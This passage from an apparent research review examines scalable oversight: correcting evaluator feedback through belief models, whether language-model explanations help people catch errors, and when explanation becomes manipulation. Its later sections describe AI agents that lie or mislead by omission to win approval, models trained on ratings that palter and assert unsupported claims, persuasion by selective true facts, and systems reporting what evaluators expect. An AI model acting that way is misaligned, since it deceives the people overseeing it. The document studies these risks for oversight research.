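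Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four tiny problems with a simulated evaluator whose exact beliefs were supplied to the program. Ordinary training failed on all four, and corrected training found the best behaviour in three. Their theory explains two of those successes, but in the third some ambiguity remained, and they attributed the result to luck. They also constructed a case where some values that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ordinary training does. The correction can therefore be unsafe even when the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly.

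### Belief models that don't match exactly

Lang and colleagues also pointed out that people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, and suggested modelling what people expect of the features that matter to them. These beliefs are simpler to describe, but nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator uses. Lang and Forré therefore ask whether a different, richer list could be used instead.

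Let $\hat\Lambda$ and $\hat E$ be the true and believed strengths in the developer's own belief model. It covers the evaluator's belief model if some linear map $\Phi$ translates her weights into the developer's features without changing either value:

$$\hat\Lambda\,\Phi = \Lambda \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat E\,\Phi = E$$

For instance, the developer may have features for "fingers touch ball" and "ball moves with hand" but none for "ball grasped". If grasping is the average of the two, both in reality and in the evaluator's mind, her weight of 1 on grasping becomes ½ on each. The developer's list can also contain hundreds of features she doesn't care about, which get a weight of 0.

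Theorem 3.2 is that a covering belief model gives the right values if it is also complete. Any weights $\hat w$ that reproduce the evaluator's ratings will do:

$$\hat E \hat w = E w \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \hat\Lambda \hat w = \Lambda w$$

The proof uses the translated weights $\Phi w$. They reproduce the ratings, because $\hat E\,\Phi w = Ew$, and they give the true values, because $\hat\Lambda\,\Phi w = \Lambda w$. In a complete belief model, all weights that reproduce the ratings give the same values, so $\hat w$ must also give the true values. The developer doesn't need to find $\Phi$ or the evaluator's own features.

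The two conditions conflict, however, because a longer list of features is more likely to cover everything the evaluator cares about but also adds more unknown weights. Two ratings were enough for the robot hand's two features, but a list of 10,000 features could require 10,000 ratings based on suitably different beliefs, and some of those beliefs might be impossible to produce in anyone.

### A language model in place of the evaluator

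Lang and Forré suggest that foundation models could supply the features. A foundation model is a large network trained on broad data, such as a language model. It has learned to represent a great many things that people care about, so its internal features might cover an evaluator's. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary, and it would go roughly like this:

1. Give a language model the full record of what the AI system did, and read off its internal features. These stand in for the true strengths.
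2. Adapt a copy of the language model to think like the evaluator, give it only what she saw, and read off the same features. These stand in for her beliefs.
3. Find the weights that best predict her ratings from the second set of features.
4. Apply those weights to the first set, and use the result as the reward for training.

A developer could adapt the copy by describing the evaluator's knowledge in a prompt or by training the copy further on her past judgments. In the payment server example, the copy would have to represent version 5 as running, as the evaluator believes, even if the original correctly represents it as not running.

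The correction depends on three assumptions, any of which could be false. First, the features must keep the same meaning after the adaptation, since the developer learns the weights from one network and applies them to the other. Second, the evaluator's values must be a weighted sum of features. A security hole that matters only while the server is online would break this assumption unless the network has a feature for that combination. Third, the copy must make the evaluator's mistakes, which is harder than knowing less, because she may have overlooked line 40 of a log that she had in front of her.

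Nobody appears to have tested the whole proposal on a language model. The closest work estimates how reliable people are rather than what they believe. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the formula for comparisons according to how well a person's feedback probably matches her true preferences. The paper reports that, in a setting where mistakes were likely, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing ones did. This result is encouraging for the general strategy of correcting feedback. But discounting unreliable feedback only limits the damage from a mistaken judgment, whereas modeling the person's beliefs is meant to recover the preference behind that judgment.

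*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each person's labels match the true preferences, alternating between updating those estimates and inferring the preferences. The method relies on disagreement between people. If ten evaluators watch the robot hand through the same camera, all ten will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will make them look reliable. Belief models would be most useful for shared mistakes like this.

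### When the estimate is wrong

Reconciliation and corrected feedback both require an estimate of $M^H$, but corrected feedback requires a less complete one. To predict which plans the engineer will find better, reconciliation needs an estimate of what she thinks each action requires and achieves, whereas a belief model only has to cover what she thinks happened. Correcting her feedback doesn't depend on persuading her, so it works even if she distrusts the agent or can't follow the consequences of a fact she accepts. It also works on ratings that people gave years ago.

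But persuading her also gives her a chance to object. Suppose she gives working payments a weight of 10 and a known security hole a weight of −3. The developer learned the first weight from her reaction to an earlier outage. She prefers version 5 to version 4 because she thinks that both keep payments running but only version 4 has the hole, and the developer learned the second weight from that preference.

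| | Payments running | Security hole | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 4 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Version 5, as the engineer sees it | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Version 5 according to the inventory file | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the file is right, the correction works very well. It turns the engineer's 3-point preference for version 5 into a 7-point preference for version 4. If the file is outdated, she was right to reject version 4, and the correction turns her rejection into an approval. Rejecting version 4 ten more times would change nothing, because the training process would attribute every rejection to the same supposed mistake. With reconciliation, she would at least have heard the claim that the server runs the old operating system, and she could have checked it.

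The estimate of the evaluator's beliefs can also be wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) tested programs that inferred rewards from the behaviour of simulated people. The programs assumed that these people understood the world correctly, but the people underestimated how often their actions would go wrong. The error in the inferred reward closely tracked the difference between how the people would act and how the programs assumed they would act. A false belief that hardly changes people's behaviour therefore causes little error in the inferred reward.

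Lang and colleagues prove something similar for feedback: if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the estimated beliefs causes an error in the values that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large, though. In the robot-hand example, suppose the developer thinks the evaluator of the side view was 5% confident that the ball was grasped, when she was certain that it wasn't. The inferred value of hovering changes from 0 to about −0.05. Now suppose that instead of the side view there is a second front view, in which she was 90% confident of a grasp, and her rating was 0.9. If the developer puts her confidence at 95%, the equation becomes $0.95 + 0.05\,w_2 = 0.9$, and the inferred value of hovering is −1. The same five-point error changes the inferred value about twenty times as much because the two front views are nearly identical.

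Collecting more ratings wouldn't expose such an error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds that belief error adds a term to the error in the learned reward, separate from the error caused by too little data. The mistaken beliefs in that work are the learning program's own, but the same distinction applies to a program that is mistaken about the evaluator.

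A good fit also doesn't show that the estimate is right. The ordinary and the corrected reading of the robot hand both explain the first rating perfectly, but they lead to opposite behaviour. A developer has to check what the evaluator believed, and the easiest way is to ask her what she thought happened. Another way is to show her what really happened in a random sample of cases and see whether her new ratings match the corrected ones. If the correction is right about the robot hand, she will lower her rating from 1 to 0 when she sees the side view. This second check requires persuading her again, but only about the sampled cases.

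A system could also tell the evaluator about the discrepancy. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) describes a program that learns a card-sorting rule from a human teacher and estimates what she thinks it has learned. When her behaviour suggests that she is wrong about this, and the discrepancy is large enough to justify an interruption, the program tells her what it is still unsure of. On the payment server, a similar rule would have the agent raise the discrepancy whenever its correction reverses the engineer's verdict, because a wrong estimate does the most harm in those cases. Dandekar and colleagues also favour changing people's beliefs over working around them, and found that simple interventions can change them.

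Checking the true strengths is harder, because someone has to know what really happened. The AI system is the obvious source of this information, if developers can train it to report truthfully. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if an evaluator grades the reports and makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable system does best by reporting what the evaluator will think, even when it has a better guess about the truth. In the robot hand example, it would report that the ball was grasped. The reported strengths would then be $(1, 0)$, the same as the believed ones, and the correction would give hovering a value of 1, just as ordinary training did.

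Lang and Forré propose reading internal features instead of asking for a report, so their method doesn't reward the language model for agreeing with the evaluator. Someone still has to decide which features reflect what happened, and the evaluator can't determine that from the front camera.

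## Do a language model's explanations help people catch its mistakes?

Correcting an evaluator's feedback afterwards requires working out what she believed when she gave it. It would be simpler to help her judge well in the first place. Language models usually explain their answers even when nobody asks, and these explanations might help her. An explanation is useful for oversight if it makes her better at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones. The reconciliation experiments provide little evidence about this because their robots were nearly always right.

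Even before language models became common, people had reasons to doubt that explanations help catch an AI system's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues showed in 2021 that explanations made people agree more often with a system's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were right. Explanations at that time were often scores for how much each feature of the input had mattered. A language model writes fluent prose, which is easier to follow and may also be easier to believe.

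### Five ways to present an answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on high school graduates recruited online. Kambhampati is one of the researchers who developed model reconciliation. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but mostly not enough to solve the problems, so they could not easily check the answers.

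The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of each person's problems correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment, on top of a $3 payment. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- the answer alone;
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace;
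- the answer with a summary of the trace, similar to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users;
- the answer with a one-sided explanation, in which a second language model argued that the answer was correct;
- the answer with a two-sided explanation, in which the second language model gave reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be wrong.

Two of the measures are the share of correct answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they accepted. The third is false trust:

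$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}$$

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
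| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

The third column uses figures from the paper's appendix. The figures in the main text are slightly different and inconsistent with the first two columns, and they include 60.4% for both traces and two-sided explanations.

The table doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. With traces, acceptance of correct answers rose by almost 15 percentage points, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed at 54%. If traces had only made people more willing to accept answers, both rates would have risen. The gap between the two rates was 6 points with the answer alone and 21 points with either a trace or a two-sided explanation. One-sided explanations widened it to 16 points,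 though people who read them also accepted slightly more wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues add in their introduction that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but false trust was in fact highest with no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge.

Traces and two-sided explanations led to equally many mistakes, but of different kinds. People who saw traces accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. Which is better depends on how often the AI system is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and people accept answers at the rates in the table. They would accept 675 correct answers and 54 wrong ones with traces, and 609 correct answers and 47 wrong ones with two-sided explanations. Two-sided explanations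 would then be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. It could easily do that much harm if the answer is a plan that endangers a payment server, but probably not if it is the answer to a homework question.

In this example, false trust would be about 7% for both groups, even though each group would have accepted about half of the wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted matters more for oversight, because it doesn't automatically fall when the system makes fewer mistakes.

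### What 25 people per condition can show

All these differences are uncertain because each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. In two of the conditions, the percentages are consistent with 24 people, not 25. Even if every judgment were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of one-sided explanations on acceptance of wrong answers would run from about −10 to +18 percentage points. Palod and colleagues didn't test that effect; every significance test in their appendix compares another condition with the two-sided one.

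Two of the 12 tests on people's judgments were significant. People accepted more wrong answers with one-sided explanations than with two-sided ones (p = 0.017), and they judged less accurately with the answer alone than with two-sided explanations (p = 0.032). Neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for running 12 tests. The appendix also compares the percentages directly, and both differences are compatible with no effect in that comparison. The intervals from the main statistical analysis are narrower than they would be if every judgment were independent, which is odd because that analysis is meant to allow for differences between people and between problems.

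People accepted wrong answers 7 points less often when they saw two-sided explanations than when they saw the answer alone. Detecting a drop of that size would take roughly 180 people per condition. The study gives a reason to run that larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that two-sided explanations help people catch more errors than traces do.

Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem are the most like an overseer of a more capable system. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with traces, 56.7% with two-sided explanations, and 46.7% with the answer alone. Those who thought they might solve the problem given time did best with two-sided explanations, at 64.0%, but only slightly better than with traces, at 61.7%. These subgroups are even smaller than the full conditions.

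Participants also said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of traces, even though the second language model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards and played no part in finding the answers. When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer. Either way, an overseer's feeling that she understands how an AI reached its answer is a poor sign that she has judged the answer correctly.

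### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found a similar pattern for one-sided explanations in a larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from a fictional assistant. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

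| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without an explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by about 5. In the exam study, the increases were about 14 and 4 points.

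Sources were more useful, lowering acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, but adding an explanation undid most of that benefit. This suggests that an overseer may not check a claim even when an explanation makes it easy to check, because a good explanation may make checking seem unnecessary. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't click them. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

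People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so some of this difference may come from differences between the questions. A more capable language model will presumably contradict itself less often, which would give its overseers fewer of these clues to its mistakes.

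*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against documents. With a tool that found relevant passages, they worked faster than with the full document and about as accurately. A language model's explanation also sped them up, but they relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Long answers seemed to make this worse.

Explanations did much better on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw a language model's explanation agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct predictions and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction agreed with 62.5% of the correct ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. Results with explanations by human experts fell between these on both measures. So explanations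 can help people both accept correct answers and catch wrong ones, although these participants still missed more than half of the errors.

One possible reason is that an LSAT question contains nearly everything a reader needs to answer it, so she can check each step of the explanation against the text. Most participants in the exam study couldn't redo the physics, and nobody can work out the population of Brazil by reasoning alone. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring explanations by whether they help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, and cites an argument that explanations rarely improve decisions because they don't help people verify the model's answers. On that view, the engineer gains more from learning where to look up the server's operating system than from a better argument for version 4.

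### Making the reasoning easier to inspect

If people struggle to check a long trace, a better display might help. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned traces into interactive diagrams with summaries that readers can expand. In a study with 18 people, the diagrams helped them understand the reasoning more accurately and with less effort than the raw text did. But people can follow a language model's reasoning and still miss an error in it.

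Other research suggests that better comprehension doesn't always come with better checking. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several formats for the same reasoning and found that the format people preferred didn't help them verify the reasoning. Simpler step-by-step traces were better for detecting and locating errors. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted flaws in chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. The more they agreed and trusted, the fewer errors they detected. They were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps themselves. This is a problem for reconciliation because a minimally complete explanation (MCE) omits as much as possible.

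A display can also show what a language model's answer leaves out. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that breaks an answer and its source papers into separate claims. It marks which of the answer's claims have support and lists relevant claims from the papers that the answer omitted. In a test, 26 researchers edited text written by a language model, with this interface and with ordinary source citations. They trusted the model less when using the interface, but they did not change its text more.

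Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and a cluttered screen. The amount of editing doesn't show whether the edits were good, so people could have fixed more errors with the same number of changes. Still, an overseer who becomes suspicious but approves the work anyway hasn't provided more oversight.

### Hearing both sides

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a stronger test of two-sided explanations. The researchers gave each of 192 people four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer and then questioned a language model before deciding. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had arranged for its initial answer to be right on three of the four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that a language model had written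 for both possible answers.

People who read both arguments ended up right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, which wasn't a significant improvement. A participant who always accepted the initial answer would have scored 75% and caught no mistakes. But the people who read both arguments moved less towards the language model's answer. Their average shift would have taken someone from 50% confidence in it to about 74%, compared with 83% for the others. They were also more accurate on the questions the language model had got wrong (p < 0.001).

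The last result is probably the best support for two-sided explanations in this literature, although Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance. However, the people who read both arguments gave final probabilities that were less accurate by a standard score. Access to evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. In a second study, participants researched a language model's long answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong.

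Debate is a more elaborate way to present both sides, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers over several rounds and a person judges which is right. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods on claims about COVID-19. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The difference in final accuracy was statistically significant.

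*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. Debate significantly raised accuracy, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy changed it from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started with lower accuracy, and the groups, of roughly 90 and 80 people, were too small to distinguish their final scores. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and letting them discuss the debate first did not raise it further.

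People were also right more often when they were confident. In pooled data from two of the experiments, 75.0% of judgments after a debate were right when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, compared with 61.3% of all judgments after a debate. An overseer could act only on the confident judgments, but they made up just 27.6% of the total.

These results favour hearing an opposing case over hearing a single advocate, but they apply imperfectly to an engineer reviewing a plan. A debate judge sees two claims presented equally, whereas the engineer already knows which plan the agent recommends. Consultancy is also a harsh test of a single advocate, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time.

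### A two-sided reconciliation explanation

Reconciliation explanations are one-sided by design. The search for an MCE stops as soon as the agent's plan looks best to the listener, and it need not include any difference that would make the plan look worse. An agent with a false task model runs the same search for statements that will make its bad plan acceptable to the listener.

The same machinery could also look for the case against. Let $E$ be an MCE. The agent would then search the remaining differences for the smallest set that makes its plan look wrong again:

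$$E^- = \arg\min_{E' \subseteq D \setminus E} |E'| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H + E + E') > C^*_{M^H + E + E'}$$

In the coding example, the MCE covers the operating system and leaves out the fraud check. $E^-$ consists of the fact that the agent's change turns the check off, because learning this is enough to make the plan look wrong to the engineer. The search has to start from an MCE because, by definition, it would find nothing after a minimally monotonic explanation (MME), even though the agent's change would still turn off the fraud check.

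This addition doesn't help with the outdated inventory file, because every statement in $D$ agrees with the agent's own task model. The agent should therefore also work out the smallest change to $M^R$ that would make it choose a different plan. Here a single change is enough. If the server has the new operating system, version 5 costs 1 and version 4 costs 2. The full explanation might read:

> I recommend installing version 4. Version 5 requires the new operating system, and according to an inventory file from March, the server runs the old one. If the server has the new one, version 5 is the better choice. Installing version 4 will turn off the fraud check.

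The engineer now knows what the plan would break, which fact the choice depends on and where that fact came from. In Palod and colleagues' study, the reasons against the answer were much vaguer. For one integral that R1 had solved correctly, the second language model listed mistakes that someone might make, such as misapplying a symmetry rule, without finding any that R1 had made. Such reasons can cast doubt on any answer, which may be why people accepted fewer correct answers with two-sided explanations than with traces.

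A specific objection can also mislead. In the Fetch example, one more true statement after the MCE can make a sound plan look as if it will fail, and the robot then has to list all three differences to answer the objection. With hundreds of differences, the objections and replies could soon become too long to read.

None of the experiments above tested this kind of explanation. A suitable test would ask people to approve or reject plans, half of them based on a false task model, and let them look up each statement. It would compare MCEs with two-sided explanations, complete lists of differences and no explanation, and count how many good and bad plans people approved with each. It should also record how many people looked anything up, since most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a source.

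## When does reconciliation become manipulation?

The search for an explanation stops as soon as the agent's plan looks best to the listener, so the criterion for success is her agreement. This criterion doesn't measure whether the plan is any good or what she later does with the beliefs the explanation leaves her with.

Only one rule in the 2017 definition, that every change to $M^H$ must agree with $M^R$, keeps the method from being a way to deceive people. Chakraborti and colleagues pointed out that a planner without this rule could give explanations that are false according to its own model "and thus deceive the human". They thought this might raise significant ethical concerns, and also considered it a source of "a rich set of exciting research problems".

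### One lie in place of several truths

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, give an example of what the rule prevents. Two teammates are searching a building after an earthquake. One takes a winding route, and the other asks why, because the old blueprint shows a direct way through a door on the left. Rubble has closed the direct way. Mentioning one pile of rubble doesn't justify the winding route, so a true explanation has to list every pile. A single false statement, that the door is blocked, would be enough.

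Let $U$ be the set of all changes the agent could make to $M^H$, true or false. Without the rule, the search looks for

$$E^{any} = \arg\min_{E \subseteq U} |E| \quad \text{such that} \quad C(\pi^*, M^H + E) = C^*_{M^H + E}$$

Since $U$ includes every true correction, $E^{any}$ is never longer than the minimally complete explanation (MCE). If it is shorter, it must contain something false. A preference for short explanations is therefore enough to make such an agent deceive people, even if nobody programmed it to.

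A false explanation can take less computation to find than a true one, even though, as Sreedharan and colleagues note, $U$ is much larger than the set of true differences. This is because the search tests short explanations first. Suppose there are 10 true differences and the MCE needs four of them. The search has to test 176 shorter explanations before it reaches the right length. If there are 100 possible statements and one false statement is enough, the search will find it within 101 tests.

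The lie also leaves the teammate worse informed than before. She now thinks a usable door is blocked, and she still doesn't know about the rubble, so she may send the next robot into it.

### Four ways to mislead an overseer

Sreedharan and colleagues reserve the word "lie" for statements that the agent knows to be false, but it is often unclear what a language model knows. *Truthful AI* (2021) therefore defines an AI lie as a false statement that some process has strongly optimised for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure to make it true. This definition is easier to apply to trained systems because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. But an explanation can mislead an overseer without containing a lie in either sense.

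The table gives four cases from the payment server and shows whether a minimally monotonic explanation (MME) or a list of all the differences would help.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would an MME help? | Would a full list help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement is false | "Version 5 takes a week to install", when the agent's task model has it taking an hour | only if the agent obeys the definition | only if the agent obeys the definition |
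| The explanation is true but relies on her other false beliefs | The agent explains the operating system and doesn't mention that its change turns off the fraud check | partly | yes, if the list is complete and she reads it |
| The agent never used the reason it gives | The agent copied version 4 from another project, then noticed the old operating system and gave that as its reason | no | no |
| The account is truthful but the task model is bad | The inventory file is outdated, or the agent really does put payments before security | no | it may expose the problem |

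The definitions of an MCE and an MME both forbid false statements, but an agent can ignore them. An MME does carry a guarantee that the listener can test: no further true difference will make the plan look wrong. Suppose a robot presents "the door is blocked" as an MME and the commander later finds the door open. The winding route looks wrong to her again, so she knows that the robot lied, had a false task model or misjudged what she believed. An MCE carries no such guarantee, so she couldn't draw that conclusion if the plan looked wrong again after an MCE.

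**Omissions.** Sreedharan and colleagues concede that even an ordinary minimal explanation could count as lying by omission, because it may rely on the listener's false beliefs. An MME rules out only omissions that could change which plan looks best. In the earlier coding example, the engineer learned from the MME that keeping the fraud check on was not part of the agent's goal, but not that the check would be turned off.

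Doctors must meet a stricter standard. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), in which a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis. The patient did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation. By that standard, leaving out a fact can wrong someone even if it would not have changed their decision.

An agent can justify an action with a reason it never used. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical robot that breaks a cup, buys a new one and explains that the old cup was dirty. Even if the cup was dirty, the owner doesn't learn that the robot broke it. A full list of the differences between their task models wouldn't help her, because it would describe a model that the robot didn't act on.

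Some invented reasons are harmless, though. In another of the survey's examples, a robot solves a mathematics problem with a complex formula, then explains the solution with a diagram. The diagram is fine for checking the answer, but it would mislead a listener who used it to predict how the robot will solve the next problem, which is closer to what an overseer has to do.

*Truthful AI* calls a system honest if it never contradicts its own beliefs, so an agent that believes an outdated inventory file and repeats it to an engineer is honest, even though she ends up with a false belief. A full list of the differences between the agent's task model and hers gives her more statements to check, but it leaves out any mistake they share.

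If the agent has an unacceptable goal, a full list will reveal it to an engineer who had assumed a better one. But the formal method still predicts that she will accept the plan, because it evaluates the plan against the agent's goal rather than hers.

### Do people object to white lies?

Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked 147 people online what they thought of misleading a teammate during the building search. They split the participants into three groups: 49 imagined misleading a human, 50 judged a robot that misled a human, and 48 imagined misleading a robot. All participants rated their agreement with seven statements on a five-point scale.

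| Scenario | Response |
|---|---|
| Belief shaping: saying that an area is already searched and clear, so that the teammate goes elsewhere | divided in all three groups |
| White lie: saying that the door is blocked | more favourable, with about 60% positive when the teammate was a robot |
| Steering: blocking the teammate's path so that they have to unlock a door the participant needs | ambivalent when one human did it to another, 60% positive when the teammate was a robot |

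Most participants either agreed or disagreed, and few were neutral. Overall, they judged a robot that misled a human almost exactly as they judged a human who did so, but they were more comfortable when the robot was the one being misled. When asked to suppose that the teammate was likely to find out, participants changed their views on belief shaping little, but they supported the white lie only if the teammate was a robot.

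The explanation with the most support was that the left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the map. This was true, but the researchers had told the first group that the speaker did not use it to choose the route. Only 15% of that group opposed giving it. Many people evidently don't mind the third failure in the table above, at least when the reason is true and the route is sound.

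The study measures approval of lies that succeed, because the statements people rated assumed the benefit, with wording such as "since it achieves greater teaming performance". Nobody acted on false information, so the study could not show the harm that a lie might cause. In the belief-shaping scenario, for example, if something delays the person who claimed the area was clear, a victim there may wait for a search that nobody is making. The statement about steering was also confusing, because it referred to providing "untrue information" in a scenario where nobody says anything.

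Sreedharan and colleagues ask how an agent could guarantee that its lie will help, a question the survey skips. The agent's sensors may be faulty, or it may have overlooked something. They think people could be much more critical of a robot that lied than of one that made an honest mistake. An overseer also has a particular reason to object. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient consents to if her doctor withholds part of the truth, and the same question applies to an engineer who approves a plan without being told everything.

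### Training for approval

A planner deceives people only if someone removes the rule that its explanations must be consistent with its own model, $M^R$, but language models never had such a rule. Chakraborti and colleagues warned in a 2020 survey that explanations generated without an explicit $M^H$ may become "whatever users find to be satisfying". Training on human ratings pushes language models toward such explanations, and Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had taught language models to mislead their raters.

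Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with a simulated shopping assistant. The user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a table of features, which may have gaps. The researchers compared small Llama language models before and after training them to satisfy users immediately. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the assistant's table showed | Claimed the product had the feature, before training | After training |
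|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the responses received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. An engineer judging by these ratings would have called the training a success.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the language model had become confused about the facts. They compared the probability $p$ that it gave to a statement, when they asked in multiple-choice form, with whether it asserted the statement to the user ($y = 1$) or denied it ($y = 0$). Their index is based on the correlation $r$ between the two:

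$$BI = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

The index is 1 if the assertions are unrelated to the probabilities and 0 if they match perfectly. A consistent liar, who always asserts the opposite, also scores 0, so the index measures indifference to the truth. Training raised it by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the language model still had the facts but became less committed to reporting them. A multiple-choice answer is only a rough measure of what a language model believes, but confusion alone is unlikely to explain a change this large.

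A rule against false statements would not have solved the problem, because the training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An investment adviser palters by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risks. Paltering was associated with worse decisions by users, and the estimated loss per paltering response nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale. Paltering then became more harmful than making claims without evidence, for which the loss stayed at roughly 0.5.

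Another language model did the labelling, and it agreed with the majority of human judges 70% to 90% of the time. The human judges often disagreed with one another, so the exact rates of paltering are uncertain. The trained models were small, and their training deliberately rewarded immediate satisfaction. The experiment shows what that incentive can do, but not how far commercial developers have allowed it to influence their products.

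### Steering people with true facts

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) uses a game called MindGames to test whether language models can plan around another person's beliefs and wishes. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the target is missing four. The game doesn't let persuaders state anything false, so it helps show how much an agent can achieve by choosing which facts to mention.

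In one example, the target dislikes fast AI development, values public trust and initially prefers proposal C. The persuader wants A. If the persuader mentions only that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader adds that B slows development and also increases public trust, the target chooses B. The researchers designed every game so that the persuader can succeed by revealing two particular facts but fails by revealing everything.

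The two facts work like an MCE because they are true and sufficient, and the target agrees. Full disclosure protects the target because the target keeps its own values throughout, whereas a full reconciliation would also have replaced its goal. This suggests changing oversight to correct the engineer's beliefs about the facts but compare the plans by her own goals.

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 and humans play the persuader against three kinds of target. In half the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, which amounts to having $M^H$. In the other half, the persuader had to find out by asking. The table gives the persuaders' success rates.

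| Target | Persuader could see $M^H$: o3 / people | Persuader had to ask: o3 / people |
|---|---|---|
| A program that strictly follows its assigned values | 65% / 22% | 6% / 29% |
| A person playing a role with assigned values | 66% / 35% | 51% / 34% |
| A person with their own views | 94% / 54% | 43% / 37% |

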